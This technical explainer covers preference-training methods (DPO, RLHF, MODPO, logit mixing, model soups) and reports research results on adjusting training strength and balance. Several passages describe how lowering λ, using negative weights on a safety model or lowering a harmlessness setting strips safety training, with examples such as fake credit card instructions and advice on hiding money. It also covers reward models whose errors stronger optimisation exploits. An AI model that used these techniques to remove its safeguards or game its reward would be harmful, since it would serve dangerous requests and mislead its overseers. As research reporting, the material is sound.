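The team trained separate models for mathematics and chat. DPO with fresh answers did about as well as GRPO on mathematics and somewhat better on this chat benchmark, so the DPO loss did not cause the offline version's weaker results. Fresh answers need scores during training, though, and here a reward model or a checking program provided them. Plain DPO's main attraction is that it needs neither, but without a source of scores it has to stay offline.

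RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, gets better results than DPO in practice, although in theory the reward model shouldn't help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling more answers from the policy creates none. It proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same result under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. The paper attributes RLHF's advantage to the fact that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for such a rule. This explanation concerns the quality of the final policy, so it is compatible with the finding that an implicit reward can recognise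 valid routes that its policy can't write.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out when RLHF or DPO should perform better, given unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the policy is capable enough but the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it avoids the reward model's errors. Small experiments with GPT-2 Large matched both predictions. The team weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last few.

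A separate reward model can also learn from fewer preference pairs. Suppose people's preferences depend on only k of the d features that a model can detect. In a simplified two-token task, Shi and colleagues show that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many pairs, ignoring constants. DPO needs more because the policy must also learn, at each token, how promising the possible continuations are, which depends on far more features than people's preferences do.

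They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 film-review experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives a reason not to generalise from any one of these comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%, and there was no online run. The five main methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at the smaller size, but by only about half a point on MATH, a harder benchmark that was not used for training. This is one researcher's preprint, mostly about school mathematics, but it suggests that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used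 for training.

None of these comparisons measured user control. A policy that scores a few points higher with PPO is still as fixed as one trained with DPO.

### The cost of the extra model

Training the reward model can take little compute. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 36 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one, with roughly 100,000 pairs. Their DPO runs took about twice as long because they made two passes over the data. PPO takes more compute, mainly because it has to generate answers during training. Best-of-n avoids that training but multiplies the compute needed for every answer the model gives users. With n = 16, each question requires 16 answers and 16 scores per criterion.

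Reinforcement learning also takes more tuning, and a good reward model doesn't guarantee a good result. Ivison and colleagues found that replacing their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one greatly improved best-of-16 results, but raised the average score after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8. With Llama 3 8B and the larger reward model, PPO raised the average from 61.3 before any preference training to 65.8, but in one run that added mathematics and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9.

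Any method that maximises a score can also exploit the score's errors. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a confident but invented reference, and the reward model wrongly gives those answers its highest score. Best-of-16 then selects a flawed answer 15% of the time, and best-of-128 does so 72% of the time. Stronger optimisation makes the reward model's mistakes more common along with the qualities it measures correctly. A new reward model trained on a few thousand pairs about reading level might reward short sentences even when the answer leaves out a warning.

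The reward score can't be used to detect this, because it rises either way. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, AlpacaEval results kept improving while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Anyone who adjusts a model with a reward model therefore needs to check the results with tests that don't rely on that reward model.

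## Changing strength and balance without more training

Best-of-n sampling needs a reward model and several complete answers to each question. An operator, meaning whoever runs the model on their own hardware, can adjust the model without these by combining it with a related one. Decoding-time realignment changes the strength of the preference training by mixing the outputs of the trained model and its reference model. Multi-objective decoding changes the balance between criteria by mixing the outputs of models that each learned one criterion. Averaging the models' parameters takes less computation than mixing their outputs, but has a weaker theoretical basis.

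### Turning the strength up or down

In the three-answer example, raising probability ratios to a power turned the ideal policy for one β into the ideal policy for another. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that this works for any reward. In the formula for the best policy, changing the penalty from β to β/λ multiplies the exponent by λ:

π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ

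The symbol ∝ means that we still have to divide the right-hand side by its total over all answers. At the original penalty, the same formula gives exp(r/β) = Z(x) · π_β/π_ref, and substituting this removes the reward. The factor Z(x)^λ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we divide by the total. That leaves

π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities instead of adding the probabilities. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, and a λ of 1 gives the trained model. Values in between weaken the effect of training, and values above 1 strengthen it, as if training had used a smaller β.

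The detail model in the example, trained with β = 0.5, gives the answers A (brief), B (detailed) and C (off topic) probabilities of 0.171, 0.760 and 0.069. The reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the mixture multiplies each answer's two probabilities and takes the square root, which gives 0.293, 0.477 and 0.117. Dividing by their total gives 0.330, 0.538 and 0.132, the same probabilities as the ideal policy for β = 1. At λ = 2, B's probability rises to 0.959.

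With a real model, the operator applies the mixture one token at a time. Before a language model produces probabilities for the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to adding multiples of logits:

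mixed logits = λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

If the trained model gives a token a logit of 3 and the reference model gives it 1, the mixed logit is 2 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 2. The operator's program runs both models on the text so far, mixes their logits, applies softmax and picks a token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

### Why mixing tokens is only an approximation

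Mixing token by token differs slightly from mixing whole answers. Suppose both models open an answer with "Usually" half the time and "Briefly" the other half. After "Usually", they continue identically. After "Briefly", the reference model tells a joke 90% of the time and gives a warning 10% of the time, while the trained model does the reverse.

At λ = 0.5, the answers that open with "Usually" have a combined score of 0.5 in the exact mixture. The joke and the warning each score √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, so the answers that open with "Briefly" have a combined score of 0.3. After rescaling, the exact mixture opens with "Usually" 62.5% of the time. The token rule uses each opening half the time, because both models do and the rule doesn't account for later words.

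The error is much larger at λ = 2, where the exact mixture would open with "Briefly" 89% of the time and the token rule would still do so 50% of the time. Correcting this would require summing over every possible continuation, the kind of sum that made Z(x) impossible to compute.

### How well it imitates retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the token rule by comparing it with models retrained at other values of β. They trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, and both showed that a smaller β would have worked better. But at high λ, the methods agreed less on how often a model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred.

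The team also applied the rule to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO. They asked it how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, at λ = 1/6 it expressed disapproval and then began a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. At λ = 10 it still objected, but words ran together and the answer became incoherent.

The token approximation is only part of the reason for incoherence at high λ, since training with a very small β can also cause over-optimisation. In another test, the team used a PaLM 2 model trained with RLHF to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new ones. The model invented arguments at low λ and did the task well at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

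On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score answers in two-turn conversations, Zephyr scored close to its best at λ = 1 and nearly as well at λ = 0.5. This result, which took little compute and no retraining, led the team to retrain Zephyr with β doubled to 0.2. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23, while its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 12.7% to 30.0%. The reference model had scored 36.5%, so the original DPO run had lost most of the model's mathematical ability, while the run with the higher β kept most of it.

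The best strength varies between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary DPO with the same kind of mixture at λ = 2. Arena-Hard measures the win rate on difficult questions, and the MT-Bench scores below are for the first turn only.

| Model | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.6% | 9.9% | 7.49 | 7.09 |
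| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 19.8% | 6.98 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 58.0% | 8.21 | 8.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 36.3% | 7.66 | 7.74 |

Doubling the strength improved both scores for the two larger models, worsened both for the smallest, and had mixed results for the 3-billion-parameter model. An operator therefore can't assume that a value of λ that works for one model will work for another.

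The same mathematics applies to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) mixed a trained image model with its reference model at each step. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixed model's scores on a measure of human preference differed from those of retrained models by an average of about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. The pictures got worse when λ was too far above 1.

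### Reducing the running cost

Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this overhead, but both require some training.

One option is to train a single model to imitate the mixture at a chosen λ. In one test, the mixture combined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, used as the reference, with a trained version that reasoned more briefly. Imitating the mixture took only 200 training steps. The resulting model used 17% fewer tokens than the reference model at λ = 0.5, 42% fewer at λ = 2 and 51% fewer at λ = 10. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 30% for the reference model, peaked at 41% with λ = 1.5 and was back to 30% at λ = 10. The resulting model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but its strength is fixed again.

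The other approach keeps λ adjustable by adding a copy of the model's bottom layer and training only that copy. The program processes each prompt with and without the extra layer, then mixes the two sets of logits. This avoids storing a second full model, but it takes extra memory for intermediate results and produces answers more slowly.

Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer with DPO for Qwen2.5 7B. The Arena-Hard win rate rose from 8.3% at λ = 0 to 45.1% at λ = 1 and 50.3% at λ = 2. The MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation rose from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 7.53 at λ = 0.5, then fell to 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2. An operator who chose λ using Arena-Hard alone would have made the model worse at follow-up questions. Equal changes in λ also had unequal effects. When the team used λ to move a model between long and short reasoning, most of the change in length came around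 λ = 0.5.

### Mixing models to change the balance

Realignment with one trained model can't change the balance between criteria, because it scales everything the model learned by the same factor. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a separate model for each criterion. Their method, multi-objective decoding, multiplies each model's logits by the preference weight for its criterion and adds the results.

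The justification is almost the same as before. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ are ideal for rewards r₁ and r₂, and both started from the same reference model with the same β. The ideal policy for the combined reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂

The reference model drops out because the preference weights sum to one. The rule is this simple because DPO and RLHF both use a KL penalty. Other penalties lead to other ways of combining the models.

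To try this on the three-answer example, we need a brevity model as well as the detail model. For the brevity model, we give A a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, and we keep β at 0.5.

| Policy | A (brief) | B (detailed) | C (off topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Detail model | 0.171 | 0.760 | 0.069 |
| Brevity model | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Equal mixture | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 |
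| 0.75 detail, 0.25 brevity | 0.348 | 0.568 | 0.084 |

The equal mixture is exactly the ideal policy for the average of the two rewards. It keeps the reference model's odds of 5 to 3 for A over B, as DPO did when half the raters preferred A and half preferred B. But a user who prefers detail can now change the preference weights and get B more often than A.

An operator can also change strength and balance together. Liu and colleagues extend their formula to several rewards by giving each trained model its own λ and giving the reference model one minus the sum of the λs. The earlier user found a warm assistant cloying but needed it to stay careful about medical advice. If the developer had trained warmth and caution into separate models, the operator could use λ = 0.5 for warmth and λ = 1 for caution, which would give the reference model a factor of −0.5.

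Equal weights don't always give preferences equal influence. Each policy reflects its reward divided by its own β, so a unit of reward counts five times as much in a model trained at β = 0.1 as in one trained at β = 0.5. Stopping a DPO run early makes the effect of a weight even harder to predict. The operator needs to measure what each setting does before labelling a slider.

### Averaging parameters instead of logits

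A model *soup* is a single model whose parameters are a weighted average of several models' parameters. Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups* in 2023, using models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes the DPO version, in which each model is trained on its own preference dataset. For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the soup's parameters are w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

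A soup needs no more time or memory per answer than one ordinary model. However, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging logits, because a network multiplies many of its parameters together. Suppose a tiny network computes an answer's logit by multiplying two parameters. If both parameters are 1 in one model and 0 in another, the logits are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the parameters instead gives 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to a logit of 0.25.

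Averaging can even destroy behaviour that both models share. If one model multiplies the parameters 1 and 1, and the other multiplies −1 and −1, both get 1, but averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this in a real network by reversing the signs of two sets of parameters that multiply each other in the last two layers of one model. The model behaved exactly as before, but soups made with it became noticeably worse.

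Soups usually work better than this because the models start from the same parameters and fine-tuning changes them little. When parameter changes are small, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to them. Averaging parameters is equivalent to averaging logits if the models differ only in a final linear layer, but this isn't guaranteed otherwise. Shi and colleagues prove that, for some networks and rewards, no average of the parameters gives the ideal policy. Even when a suitable average exists, the preference weights may not be the right proportions for it.

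In one of their experiments, a DPO soup did worse on verbosity than each of the models it combined. They trained three Mistral-7B models on pairs chosen for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopping early to test imperfect models. A reward model scored the three models between 44.4 and 44.9 for verbosity, but the soup, which combined them in equal proportions, scored 41.9. Mixing the same models' logits gave 45.6.

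### Results against soups and retraining

Shi and colleagues report that multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than a soup when three criteria were weighted equally. They trained three Llama 2 7B models with PPO, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and used existing reward models to score answers to 2,000 prompts. The gain is small in absolute terms, with an average score of 0.44 for multi-objective decoding and 0.39 for the soup.

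The table shows the scores at other settings, as the preference weight on helpfulness rose and the remainder was split equally between the other two criteria.

| Preference weight on helpfulness | Mixed logits: helpful | Mixed logits: harmless | Mixed logits: humour | Soup: helpful | Soup: harmless | Soup: humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
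| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 | 1.34 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 | 1.73 | −0.92 | −0.23 |
| 1 (helpfulness model alone) | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |

Both methods gave basic control over the balance. Helpfulness rose with every increase in its preference weight, while harmlessness and humour fell, and the range was wide. But at the same preference weights, the soup was more helpful, less harmless and less funny than the mixed logits in all ten mixed settings. The soup had the higher weighted score in three of those settings, including both that put most of the preference weight on helpfulness.

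The humour model alone averages 0.66 across the three criteria, higher than either method's equal mixture. This is consistent with the theory, because the mixture maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and a single-criterion model can gain reward by diverging further. The same happens in the three-answer example, where the brevity model alone has an average reward of 0.476 and the equal mixture has 0.458. It's unclear whether this fully explains the result in the real experiment, because the team always picked the token with the highest mixed score instead of sampling, so it couldn't measure the divergence from the reference model.

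When the team compared the criteria two at a time, mixed logits beat soups on every pair, but retraining with PPO for each balance did better on harmlessness and humour. A separate test used two DPO models, one trained on pairs labelled for helpfulness and the other on pairs labelled for safety. In that test, mixed logits generally beat soups but did slightly worse than MODPO, which trains a new model for each balance.

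Multi-objective decoding can also combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, with two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. With a preference weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0, below each of the three models on its own. These models don't meet the conditions of the proof, because they have different reference models and one never had preference training. An operator would therefore have to test each setting.

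Changing the balance without retraining saves compute mainly by reducing the number of training runs. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured the training time needed to cover eleven balances between harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama 2 7B. Training a model for each balance took 102 GPU hours, while training the two models to be combined in a soup took 18.5. Training a single conditioned model, which reads the preference weights from its prompt, took 9, so reusing separate models doesn't necessarily require the least training time.

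### Newer versions

Later methods try to improve the mixture instead of using the preference weights directly. Lee and colleagues describe Bone Soups, which trains each ingredient on a mixture of rewards instead of a single one. For example, one model might be trained on 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. To aim for 60% helpfulness, the operator would combine their parameters in proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. When Lee and colleagues tested for humour and helpfulness, Bone Soups performed best among the methods that combine models after training. However, its results depended on the reward shares used to train the ingredients.

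*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) lets the proportions vary with the text and across the network's layers. An evolutionary search finds settings along the Pareto front, which the operator can reuse without retraining. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines parameter merging with changes to the logits during decoding. Both methods allow finer adjustments than a fixed average but need more preparation than one multiplication and addition per logit.

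An operator can also train a small model and apply its changes to a larger one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes this approach, called emulated fine-tuning. The trained small model and its reference model together provide a reward for each token, and the operator adds the difference between their logits to the logits of a large model that has not had the same training. This avoids preference training on the large model but requires running three models for every token.

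### What the operator needs, and who gets the control

| Method | Models needed | Models run for each token | What the models must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time realignment | The trained model and its reference model | 2 | Vocabulary |
| Multi-objective decoding | One per criterion | One per criterion | Vocabulary |
| Soup | One per criterion | 1 | Architecture and starting parameters |

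Mixing logits requires the full set of logits at every step, so users of a chat service that returns only text cannot do it. The models must also divide text into the same tokens, since adding one model's logit for "dose" to another's logit for "cat" would be meaningless.

Liu and colleagues point out that many developers of open models publish both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, which an operator can use as the pair to change strength. Changing balance requires separate models for the criteria, and developers seldom have a reason to publish these if they intended to release only one compromise between the criteria.

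Memory can be the main obstacle to mixing several large models. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use by storing each criterion as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works with a shared base model. The program must still compute each model's logits for every token. A soup avoids this extra computation, but each balance needs its own set of parameters. With mixed logits, the same loaded models can serve users who want different balances, because only the preference weights change.

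The operator decides who can use these controls. A company could offer its customers a slider for λ or for the preference weights, or it could choose one setting for everybody without telling them. In the second case, customers have no more control than they would with an ordinary DPO model.

Operators also have a reason to limit the control they give users. Lowering λ to make an assistant less cloying also weakens its safety training, as in the fake credit card example. Preference weights can do more damage than a low λ if users can make them negative. Shi and colleagues gave their helpfulness model a preference weight of 5 and their safety model −4, and the mixture encouraged a user who asked about burning down a house. Its harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness model alone, so subtracting the safety model had made the assistant more harmful without any harmful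 training. An operator could rule out negative preference weights and set a minimum for harmlessness, but would still have to check the answers at every setting users can reach.

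## Training a model for a chosen balance of criteria

Soups and logit mixing produce balances that no model was trained for. A developer can instead train for a chosen balance, using either a separate model for each balance or one conditioned model that takes the balance as input. Both approaches need separate labels or scores for each criterion.

### One model for each balance

DPO loss weighting is the simplest way to train for a given balance. The developer labels pairs separately for each criterion, trains on all of them at once, and multiplies each pair's loss by the preference weight of its criterion.

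This averages labels instead of rewards, so strong preferences count for too little. In the three-answer example, suppose raters judging detail prefer the detailed answer B to the brief answer A by a reward difference of 1, while raters judging brevity prefer A by a difference of 5. At equal preference weights, the combined reward favours A by 2. But B wins 73.1% of the comparisons on detail and 0.7% of those on brevity, an average of 36.9%. DPO fits that average with a reward difference of only 0.54 in A's favour.

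To combine the rewards themselves, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, developed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). With two criteria, the relationship between a reward and its ideal policy, on which DPO rests, also holds for the weighted sum:

w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The developer has pairs labelled for the first criterion, and those labels depend only on r₁. Solving for r₁ gives

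r₁(x, y) = (β/w₁) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − (w₂/w₁) r₂(x, y) + (β/w₁) log Z(x)

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the term with Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ( (β/w₁) · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] − (w₂/w₁) · [ r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l) ] )

This is the DPO loss, except that MODPO divides β by the preference weight of the labelled criterion and subtracts a term that depends on the other criterion. A reward model trained beforehand supplies r₂. With more than two criteria, the subtracted term is the sum of the weighted reward differences for all criteria except the labelled one. Zhou and colleagues call this term the margin, but it differs from the margin between implicit rewards in a DPO log.

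The factor w₂/w₁ scales the other criterion's reward gap in the loss. It is 1 when the preference weights are equal and 9 when the labelled criterion's weight is 0.1. The table applies the loss to a pair in which B is labelled as better than A for detail. As in the last section, B's reward for detail is 1 higher than A's, A's reward for brevity is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5.

| Preference weight on detail | β/w₁ | w₂/w₁ | Policy's part at the optimum | Margin's part | Total | Odds of B against A |
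|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | −8 | 9 | 1 | 0.12 |

The total is 1 in every row because the labels are always the same: 0.731 of detail raters prefer B, and σ(1) is 0.731. The margin changes how much of that preference the policy has to express. At equal preference weights, the margin accounts for all of the preference, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds. At a weight of 0.1, the policy has to favour A by a factor of about eight, even though it trains on labels that mostly favour B.

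Errors in the brevity reward model have the same effect on the ideal policy as they would in RLHF, despite the factor of 9. If the model overstates a gap by 0.1, the ideal policy's combined reward is off by 0.09. The factor does affect which labels the policy learns from. At the start of training, a pair labelled B over A already has a total of 9 and a loss near zero, so it hardly changes the policy. The pairs labelled A over B start at −9 and cause almost all of the change. If the data contains only the majority label for this pair, nothing pushes the policy towards A, and the user's preference for brevity has little effect there.

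### MODPO's results and cost

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method where they could measure the true rewards. They treated two existing reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, as ground truth and used them to relabel 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that invite harmful answers. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, they used each method to train for six balances of helpfulness and harmlessness.

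MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's, and consistently better than those of DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because refusing to answer is an easy strategy to learn through reinforcement learning. With β = 0.5, MODPO led by more but also diverged somewhat more from the reference model.

They then used the original human labels and had GPT-4 judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judge helpfulness. MODPO again achieved better trade-offs between the two. On long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, it also beat RLHF when they combined raters' overall preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The weight on overall preference went as low as 0.1, which makes the margin factor large, but the results were still good. However, the reward models that guided training also scored the answers.

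With a high preference weight on accuracy, the models made fewer unsupported claims, but they sometimes did this by copying the passage word for word. A user who moved a slider towards accuracy would therefore get fewer mistakes but, on some questions, no real answer.

| Task | MODPO, GPU hours per model | Multi-objective RLHF, GPU hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long answers | 9.4 | 34.0 |

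Training each model takes little compute, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of criteria. At 4 GPU hours per model, the figure for the safety task, covering two criteria in steps of 0.1 takes 11 models and 44 GPU hours. Three criteria take 66 models and 264 hours. Zhou and colleagues tried three criteria in steps of a third, which needs 10 models, and MODPO still outperformed RLHF. The reward models add little to the total compute, because the developer trains them once and reuses them for every balance.

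The user controls the balance by choosing a model from this menu. How well they can predict the model's behaviour depends on how well the developer tested it. A user who wants something between two models needs a soup or mixed logits. Equal steps in the preference weights don't guarantee equal steps in behaviour. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front.

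A weighted sum also can't express every preference. The parent from the painkiller example might want no dangerous information at all and, beyond that, as much help as possible. But a weighted sum that gives helpfulness any weight lets a large enough gain in helpfulness make up for some danger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine this way.

### Scores in the prompt

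A conditioned model uses one set of parameters in place of a menu of separate models. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from Mistral-7B. The user starts the prompt with a score for one or more criteria, such as a 5 for helpfulness. Each score is a target level, not a weight relative to the other criteria. Helpfulness and honesty have five levels each, and harmlessness has two.

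Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 examples, about half of them ordinary conversations. In the rest, the prompt includes scores that match the quality of the answer, so the model learns what a 2 or a 5 looks like. The second stage is DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, where the requested scores determine which answer is preferred. If a criterion has a requested score, an answer loses points for every step it is above or below that score. If it doesn't, the answer's own score on that criterion is added to its points.

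Suppose two answers both score 4 for honesty, but one scores 3 for helpfulness and the other 5. If the prompt requests a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty uncontrolled, the settings Guo and colleagues used count the honesty score in full and subtract half a point for each point of distance from the requested helpfulness. The less helpful answer then gets 4 points and the more helpful one gets 3. Requesting a helpfulness of 5 reverses the result, so the same two answers can teach the model opposite preferences, depending on the prompt.

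GPT-4 scored the models from 1 to 10. On MT-Bench, the helpfulness test, the results for each requested score were as follows.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with scores | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| The same, then plain DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| The same, then DPO with scores | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Fine-tuning alone gave users a working control with a range of 2.15 points. Plain DPO then cut the range to 0.37 by raising scores at the low settings almost to the level of those at the high ones. Guo and colleagues attribute this to plain DPO prioritising performance over control. For harmlessness, the effect of the control reversed slightly, with scores of 7.50 at the low setting and 7.20 at the high one. The range for honesty was already small and hardly changed, going from 0.52 points to 0.48.

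Rank correlation would not reveal most of the damage that plain DPO does to the helpfulness control. The five scores are still nearly in the right order, with a correlation of 0.9, but the difference between the lowest and highest settings is now too small to be much use.

DPO with scores restored the control and widened its range to 5.63 points, but the steps are very uneven: more than half of the change comes between settings 2 and 3, and moving from 4 to 5 adds only 0.05. On honesty, asking for 3 gave a less honest model than asking for 2. The wide range is less useful than it looks, because few people want a deliberately unhelpful answer and the settings they would use differ the least.

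The new control also lets users lower harmlessness, which a developer may not want to offer. At the low setting for harmlessness, the score on jailbreak prompts fell to 1.56, compared with 5.10 after fine-tuning alone. The model can also give harmful answers when the user simply leaves harmlessness unspecified. In one example, the user asked how to hide money from the police and specified only helpfulness 5 and honesty 5. The model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When the user also specified harmlessness 5, the model warned that this was illegal and suggested legal ways to manage wealth.

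### An average that no single setting achieves

Guo and colleagues report that their model averages 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.38 for plain DPO on the same data. But they measured each criterion with that criterion set to 5. The table gives the results when the same setting is used for all three tests.

| Model and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
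|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Best setting for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness settings have lower averages than plain DPO. Each improves its own criterion but considerably worsens the other, so the trade-off between the two remains. The honesty setting beats plain DPO on every criterion, though only by 0.13 on harmlessness. Its average equals that of Curry-DPO, which trains on the criteria in separate rounds and offers no user control.

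A user could get the result of 7.69 if somebody chose the right setting for each question. A person asking for help with an essay can request helpfulness, and an operator who expects jailbreaks can request harmlessness. An assistant that receives both kinds of prompt through the same channel would first need a way to tell them apart.

### Pairs whose winner depends on the instructions

A control can also use ordinary sentences instead of scores. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) puts the desired style in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. Each pair of answers appears in the training data twice, with the preference reversed to match the system prompt. For example, a plain film review is preferred over an absurd one when the prompt asks for plain, conventional writing, and the reverse holds when it asks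 for something fragmented and absurd.

The system prompts let DPO fit both of these labels without any change to the loss. Otherwise the labels would cancel out, like those of the raters who split evenly between brief and detailed answers.

Gallego created the training data without human raters. He started from four rubrics, which are detailed marking guides, and had two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, write answers aimed at a low, moderate or extremely high score on each. The same models condensed every combination of rubric and level into a system prompt of two or three sentences. This produced 900 training examples, and he trained adapters for five models with one pass over them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then marked the models' answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as correct if its mark fell in the band for the requested level.

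| Model | Correct level, before | Correct level, after | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Even before training, the models put the levels in roughly the right order, so a well-written prompt gave users a fair amount of control. Training mostly helped the models reach the requested level. Phi-4 hit the correct band 9 percentage points more often, though its rank correlation barely changed. However, the bands are coarse, and any mark from 40 to 92.5 counts as moderate.

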